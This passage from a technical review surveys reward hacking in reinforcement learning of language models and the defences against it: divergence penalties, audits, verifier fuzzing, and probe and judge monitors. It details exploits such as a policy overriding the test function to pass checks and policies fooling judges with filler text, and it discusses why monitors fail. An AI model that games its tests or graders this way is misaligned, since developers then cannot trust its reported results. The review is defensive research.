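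A one-parameter example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the policy produces an exploit with probability $q$ and earns 1 for it and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the log-odds of the exploit. The gradient of the expected reward is $q(1-q)$, which is about 0.01 when exploits make up 1% of responses, 0.25 at 50%, and about 0.01 again at 99%. The penalty is largest at 50% and vanishes when every response is an exploit. Below 50% it holds the exploit back, and above 50% it pushes the policy toward exploiting every time. It would treat a correct answer the same way.

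The size of the gradient is therefore an unreliable warning sign. In the GSM8K runs with a judge, it rose as the policy began to fool the judge, so a developer watching it would have noticed a change. With a flat exploit, it would rise while the exploit took over the policy and then settle, as it does when a model has learned to solve the problems.

### Making rare responses cost more

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare a response used to be. The chi-squared divergence,

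$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right],$$

uses the ratio itself. The next table shows the price of raising an exploit to 50% of responses from different starting points. Its last column gives the KL in the opposite order, which some researchers have proposed for other reasons.

| Initial rate of the exploit | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, nats | $\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, nats |
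|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 24 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.91 | 2,499 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.21 | about 250,000 | 0.69 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for chi-squared with a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ over the initial policy's responses. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then any policy that produces only responses the initial policy could produce satisfies

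$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This follows from writing the standardised proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. Subtracting the error's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain leaves the minimum gain that must come from the true reward.

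The guarantee suggests penalising $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with a weight of $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. In the earlier example with 2% correct answers, 1% exploits and 97% rejected responses, the correlation $r$ is 0.81 and the weight is 0.10. A policy that always exploits then scores 0.01, less than the initial policy's 0.03. Under the KL penalty at β = 0.2, it scored 0.08 and looked like an improvement. To set the weight, a developer must estimate $r$ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the initial policy's responses.

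The best policy under this penalty still gives one exploit for every two correct answers. Under KL, chi-squared and any other penalty that averages a convex function of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses, the ratio at the optimum depends only on the reward, so equally rewarded responses keep their initial odds relative to each other. The guarantee covers only reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, which is ending up with a lower true reward than the initial policy. A model that goes from 2% correct to 67% correct isn't hacking by that definition, even if the other third of its answers are exploits.

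Chi-squared has a clearer advantage when a rare exploit outscores honest work. At the optimum, it multiplies a response's initial probability by a factor that grows linearly with the reward, while KL's factor grows exponentially. In the example with 20% honest answers and an exploit that starts at one in 10,000, the useful weights run from about 0.04 to 0.50 for KL and from about 0.00003 to 0.19 for a plain $\chi^2$ penalty. A developer who can't measure the exploit is much more likely to choose a weight in the chi-squared range by luck. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared penalties also tended to work over a wider range of weights.

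In their language model test, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty. They trained with RLHF against a small reward model and measured the true reward with a larger one. The initial policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Over five seeds, the best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. The difference of 0.13 is about half the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, although the chi-squared runs varied less.

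A chi-squared penalty is also a problem for long reasoning, because chi-squared is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$. A long response with a total KL of 164 nats, like the earlier one, therefore has a chi-squared of at least $10^{71}$. A penalty on whole responses would overwhelm any reward.

### Penalising where the policy ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the divergence penalty so that it compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it reaches and actions it takes in them. The change makes no difference for a model that writes a single response, because its occupancy measure is the same as its distribution of responses, but it matters when an action changes what the policy will face next.

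They illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the initial policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising actions did not improve on the initial policy's true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and the action-based KL penalty ended at −73.4. Penalising occupancy raised the true reward to −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Here most of the improvement came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little.

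The drawback is that the occupancy divergence cannot be computed directly. The researchers train a second network, a discriminator, to tell which of the two policies a situation came from, and use its output to estimate how much more often the current policy visits each situation. The penalty is only as good as this estimate. The researchers expect the approach to matter for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not test it on any.

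Kwa and colleagues reply that the weakness they found in KL under heavy-tailed rewards also applies to occupancy. Their objection is sound for occupancy-based KL but mostly doesn't apply to chi-squared. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the mean reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so if the variance is finite, a small chi-squared allows only a small gain.

A reward that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ is heavy-tailed and has a standard deviation of 0.87. A policy can raise the mean of this reward by 20 if one in 750 of its responses earns more than 10,000. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is then 0.027 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 1.8 million. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the correlation $r$ is undefined and the guarantee no longer holds.

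### Reversing the KL

Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) want a penalty that gives the policy more room. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, they argue that the usual penalty keeps models within the solutions that the base model already knows. Their method, RAPO, penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, often called the forward KL, and adds an entropy bonus. The forward KL penalises the policy for dropping behaviour that the reference has but barely penalises new behaviour. For a response that the reference never gives, the optimal probability is proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where β is the weight of the entropy bonus.

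This protects less well against exploits. In the table above, raising an exploit to half of all responses adds at most 0.69 nats of forward KL, however rare the exploit was at first. The forward KL does penalise a complete takeover, since it grows without limit as the original responses vanish. The entropy bonus makes the problem worse by pulling equally rewarded responses toward equal probability, so an exploit that starts out rarer than the correct answer gains on it.

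RAPO was meant for exploration, so Deng and colleagues measured how many AIME problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. With RAPO, the larger model solved 80.9% of the 2024 problems, against 74.4% with GRPO and the usual KL penalty and 77.7% for the base model. On the 2025 problems, the figures were 71.4%, 65.7% and 64.6%, in the same order. With the smaller model, RAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the 2024 problems and slightly better on the 2025 ones.

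With so many attempts, this measure doesn't reliably distinguish discovery from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the correct answer within 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a more varied policy will guess more answers correctly by luck, and a verifier that checks only the final answer will accept them.

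### Penalising only doubtful responses

The constraints so far apply to every response. *GARDO* (He et al.) argues that only responses with misleading rewards need a penalty, and that penalising the others just slows learning. For each generated image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share that it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others gets an uncertainty score of 0.60. The KL penalty applies only to the highest-scoring 10% or so of the batch. GARDO also resets the reference to the current policy whenever the KL passes a threshold or after a set number of steps.

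One experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, with text accuracy as the proxy reward. Within 600 steps, training without a penalty raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, from 9.70 to 8.11. With a KL penalty on every image, the HPSv3 score was 9.89, but accuracy reached only 0.86. GARDO came close to the better result on each measure, with an accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75.

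Results were more mixed on a second task, following complex prompts. GARDO matched the unpenalised run's proxy score of 0.95, against 0.81 with the uniform penalty, but its HPSv3 score fell to 9.27, below the initial model's 9.70 and the uniform penalty's 10.17. GARDO also includes a bonus for varied images, and without it the HPSv3 score was 8.61, so the selective penalty was not solely responsible for the preserved quality. Two of the paper's "unseen" quality measures are weaker evidence than HPSv3 because they are also the reward models used to pick out doubtful images.

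For language models, a selective penalty could lower the share of exploits among accepted responses in cases where a uniform one cannot. In the earlier example, 2% of initial responses are correct and 1% are exploits, and both earn a reward of 1. Suppose a second check flags every exploit and no correct answer, and the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio only from the rewards of flagged responses. For any positive β, the objective is then highest when exploits fall to $1/e$ of their initial rate, or 0.37% of responses, and the rest are correct. With the uniform penalty, a third of accepted responses were exploits whatever the value of β.

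The improvement comes entirely from the second check. He and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it depends on extra reward models. For reasoning tasks, the equivalent would be a second grader that detects what the first one misses. An exploit that gets past both graders would face no penalty, while a uniform penalty would at least have slowed its spread.

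## Can better grading replace the penalty?

Better grading can make exploits rarer while correct answers become more common, which a KL penalty can't do. This requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong, and neither the policy nor the verifier supplies that information. A developer can get it by checking a sample of accepted responses, testing the grader before training, or running a second check during training. In small experiments, sample checks and second checks have almost eliminated particular exploits. Both methods are harder to apply when the only grader is a judge.

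### Why the training record doesn't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the record of an RLVR run can guarantee that accepted errors become less common without correct answers becoming less common too. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, response and verifier verdict, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at every step.

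The proof swaps the labels "correct" and "exploit" on accepted responses. In the earlier example, 2% of the initial policy's responses are correct, 1% are exploits and the other 97% are rejected. After the swap, the responses and their probabilities are the same, but the 2% group is wrong and the 1% group is right. The verifier accepts both groups either way.

Two training runs, one with the original labels and one with the swapped labels, produce identical records if they use the same random choices. Both runs start from the same policy, so they sample the same responses. The verifier returns the same rewards, and the trainer makes the same update. The next step therefore starts from the same policy in both runs, and so does every later step.

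Suppose a developer uses the record to adjust training, and the adjustment shrinks the 1% group while the 2% group grows. Exploits fall and correct answers rise under the original labels, but the reverse happens under the swapped labels. Because the records match, the developer would make the same adjustment in both runs, and it would fail in one of them. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both runs.

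Detecting exploits fails for the same reason. A monitor that raises an alarm when exploits are present would raise it just as often if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor that classifies a particular accepted answer as right or wrong is mistaken at least half the time under one of the two labellings.

In an appendix, Moya and colleagues extend the argument to the KL penalty. The penalty depends only on the current and reference policies, and swapping the labels changes neither, so penalised runs also match at any β. As calculated earlier, a KL limit restricts how far the exploit rate can rise or fall, so it keeps exploits rare only if they started out rare.

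Gradient regularisation has the same weakness, because the reward gradient doesn't depend on the labels either. If a verifier accepts everything, the reward is always 1 and the gradient is zero, so the regulariser has no effect, no matter how many accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues also simulated a policy with two equally common groups of accepted responses. Without regularisation, the first group grew throughout the run and the second shrank. With the strongest regularisation, the first group shrank instead, but for less than a quarter of the run. Tuning the weight changed which group shrank, but nothing in the run showed which group should shrink.

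This result rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task if someone knows something about it. For example, a reviewer who knows that no honest solution rewrites its own tests can rule out any labelling that marks a solution that does so as correct. In the DAPO problem with the answer 19, a person who reads the working can see that $10 - 3\sqrt{6}$ is wrong.

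### Correcting the update with audits

An audit, in the sense Moya and colleagues use, is a trustworthy verdict on whether an accepted response is really correct. To show what a correction based on audits has to overcome, they work out how fast exploits gain on correct answers. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of correct answers and exploits, $p$ their sum, and $q$ the exploits' share of accepted responses. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, exploits and rejected responses. Under training on the verifier's reward alone,

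$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The term with $q$ is never negative and, other things equal, grows with the exploits' share, because exploits the policy already produces contribute to the reward gradient. The other term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers.

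In the simulations, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses, and the reward it gave rose in every run. Correctness rose throughout when exploits initially made up 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. At a 30% starting share, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make correctness decline early instead of late, or prevent the decline. A developer therefore can't predict from the initial exploit share alone whether correctness will fall during training.

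Their correction uses audits to estimate $h$, the direction in which a change to the weights makes exploits more common. The trainer audits each accepted response with probability $\rho$ and counts each exploit it finds $1/\rho$ times, to make up for the ones it missed. It could then simply move the weights against $h$, but correct answers share those weights and might become rarer too. So it first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the gradient of the acceptance rate:

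$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right).$$

For a small step, this correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Accepted responses are either correct or exploits, so any probability the correction takes from exploits goes to correct answers. Exploits become rarer overall if $\lambda$ is large enough that the correction reduces them more than the verifier's reward increases them. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, accurate audits that cover every exploit the policy produces, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer.

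They tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, which gives a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. Before RL, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses, with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table shows the results on test prompts.

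| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO, moving directly against $h$ | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

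Removing the part of $h$ along $g$ did not change the final result, but it helped early on. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on separate prompts was 85.0% with the removal and 65.6% without it.

Auditing every accepted response amounts to having a perfect grader, so the runs that audited a quarter of them are more informative. They needed only 72 audits each, compared with 293 for full auditing. But the exploit was easy to find because it made up more than half of the accepted responses from the start. If only one accepted response in 1,000 were an exploit, 72 audits would have a 7% chance of finding one. If exploits grew to 5%, the chance would be about 98%, so developers need to keep auditing as training goes on.

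The trainer could also use the same labels directly in the reward. If it subtracts $1/\rho$ from the reward of each exploit that an audit finds, exploits earn 0 on average. The KL penalty alone could not create this difference in reward between exploits and correct answers. In the example with 2% correct answers and 1% exploits, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 then gives 75% correct answers and 0.25% exploits, instead of 55% and 27%.

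### Testing the verifier before training

Some verifiers accept wrong responses because of bugs that a developer can find before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) looks for such bugs with fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on many awkward inputs to see which ones it gets wrong. Ray wrote verifiers with deliberate bugs for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python functions, along with a strict version of each, and ran both versions on generated wrong responses of known types. Any response that the buggy version accepts and the strict one rejects points to a bug.

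The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray planted these bugs, so the figures aren't estimates of how often real verifiers fail. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero. For code, no longer accepting printed output as proof cut the share from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

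Ray also ran some of the arithmetic cases through math-verify, a widely used open-source checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. Those 10 contained the reference value in the text but didn't state it as a final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the answer format the developer requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones, but failed to parse 24% of the responses, compared with 10% for math-verify.

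Fuzzing takes little compute. Ray's experiments ran without a GPU and trained no language model. But fuzzing finds only the kinds of mistake that someone thinks to generate, whereas a KL penalty gives some protection against unknown exploits that the initial policy rarely produces. When fuzzing finds several bugs, the patch experiment by Li and colleagues suggests first fixing those that can be exploited on many prompts.

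### Which errors matter most

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR and concludes that the kind of error affects training more than the error rate. Random errors usually just slow learning, but errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stall training or make it collapse, even if they are rare at first.

Two of the reviewed experiments show the contrast. In one, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the other, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

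Random grading errors can do more harm when training includes a KL penalty. These errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and incorrect responses, and Rad and colleagues use the reduced gap, $J$, as an index. Suppose the initial policy solves a problem 10% of the time. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy solves it 94% of the time with a perfect verifier but only 58% of the time if $J = 0.5$. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always be right in both cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a KL penalty and no clipping in which random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so the penalty was not the only cause.

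They also find that whether a verifier tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it checks. Programs that match answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. On one maths test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model to recover lost credit may therefore introduce errors that the policy can exploit. One safer design uses a small model only to recheck responses that the rule-based checker rejects. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step, though its designers did not report how many wrong answers the small model accepted.

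Repairing programming tests can take little work or money. In Zhang's coding experiments, where leaky tests rewarded wrong programs, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the rewarded errors. In another project that Gupta and Joshi review, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

The evidence on defences during training is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against triggerable errors in RL, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

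### Catching exploits during training

Researchers compared several interventions in the same coding environment. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems for 200 steps. A function called `run_tests()`, named in the prompt, checked each solution. If the model defined its own `run_tests()`, its version replaced the real one. Before training, the model did this in 0.09% of responses. It discovered the exploit after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it exploited the tests in 79% of responses.

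Most of the interventions used a monitor to flag exploits. The trainer then either subtracted the reward for passing the tests (a penalty) or left the flagged response out of the update (screening). The researchers trained three models with each combination.

- **Perfect monitor.** This monitor used the full set of real tests. Penalties kept exploits at about 0% and screening at 0.9%, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Screening let exploits creep up slightly, apparently because correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the updates.
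- **Probe.** A simple classifier read the model's internal activations. It was only 80% accurate during training, but with a penalty no run learned to exploit the tests. With screening, one did. To train the probe, the researchers needed examples from models that had already learned exploits.
- **Judge.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, flagged 85–95% of exploits but was right only about half the time overall, because it also flagged many honest responses. Penalties still gave some protection, but two of three runs with screening learned to exploit the tests. Coding accuracy suffered in both cases.
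- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, a system prompt told the model that only passing the tests mattered, or that exploiting them was allowed. The researchers removed it afterwards, in the hope that the exploit would disappear with it. This gave modest protection that varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt lowered coding accuracy the most.

A monitor that is right 90% of the time can still fail to make exploits unprofitable. In this environment, passing the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting 0.5. With a 3-point penalty, a flagged exploit earned 0.5 and an unflagged one 3.5, for an average of 0.8. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so training still favoured the exploit over honest failure. A 4-point penalty would have lowered the exploit's average to −0.1, but also punished honest solutions more whenever the monitor flagged them by mistake.

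Monitors can also become less accurate as the policy changes. In the few runs where the policy learned to exploit the tests despite a probe or judge, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In one of these runs, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was worse at spotting exploits in long responses.

The researchers don't mention a KL penalty when describing their settings, and none of their comparisons tests one. A penalty would have suited this environment better than most, because the initial model succeeded on about 20% of its attempts at the training problems. On a typical problem, the optimal policy under the penalty would therefore give about 220 correct answers for every exploit. But nearly every accepted response would still be an exploit on problems the initial model could not solve at all.

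### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Usable with only a judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A reference policy | Memory for a second model, slower learning | Yes, with mixed results |
| Audits | Reliable verdicts on a sample of accepted responses, throughout training | Labels and extra gradient computations | Yes, if an expert or a better grader can label responses |
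| Fuzzing | Responses known to be wrong, or a stricter verifier | Engineering time | Yes, with obviously wrong responses |
| Monitor with penalty or screening | A way to recognise the exploit | Lost accuracy when the monitor flags honest work | Yes, if someone can say what an exploit looks like |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that permits the exploit | Lower accuracy, unreliable protection | Yes |

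The KL penalty is the only one of these methods that needs no information about what a good or bad response looks like. This makes it easy to add to any run, but it also means the penalty doesn't distinguish exploits from correct answers. Running a probe takes more computing. In the LeetCode experiments, it required a fifth GPU and added about half an hour to the usual three hours, for a total of about $60 per run.

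### When there is only a judge or a reference solution

Moya and colleagues' swap argument also applies to judges, because a judge's scores stay the same whichever of the responses it scores highest are actually correct. Training on those scores therefore gives no guarantee either. But developers can test a judge before training without a strict version to compare it with. A response consisting of a single colon is wrong by any standard, so a judge that accepts it has a bug.

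Gupta and Joshi report that, across a set of such responses, including single symbols and generic openings like "Thought Process:", Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6% on average and GPT-o1 accepted 6.0%. Training can also lead policies to exploit these weaknesses. In one run against a vulnerable judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

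Retraining the judge on responses that fool it can help. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, this reduced the average number of wrong responses the judge accepted during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time. Each round of retraining covers only the weaknesses found by its search, so developers would need to repeat the process.

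Audits are still possible, but the auditor must be more reliable than the judge. Occasional access to a trusted grader may not be enough. In controlled arithmetic tasks, training on the trusted grader every tenth step allowed a stalled run to improve slowly, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Which responses are checked may matter as much as how many. In training that used the model's own majority answer as the reference, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

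If a reference solution exists but no program can compare answers with it, a trainer can drop the judge and reward the policy according to the probability it gives the reference answer after its own reasoning. On general questions, this reward scored about 0.90 at separating correct from incorrect responses, compared with 0.61 for a rule and 0.69 for a model verifier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The policy has no judge to exploit, but it gets too little credit for correct answers worded differently from the reference. DAPO avoids that problem, for tasks that allow it, by rewriting questions to have integer answers.

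Open-ended tasks often have no reference answer or reliable verifier, so judges score responses against a list of criteria called a rubric. A better judge doesn't help if the criteria are wrong. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with a strong judge and a rubric scored well, but judges comparing responses without the rubric preferred the initial policy on 78.4% of prompts. Reasoning judges did not solve the problem in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the policy learned to produce responses that also misled the gold standard. In these settings, having a person read a sample of the responses may be the only independent check available.
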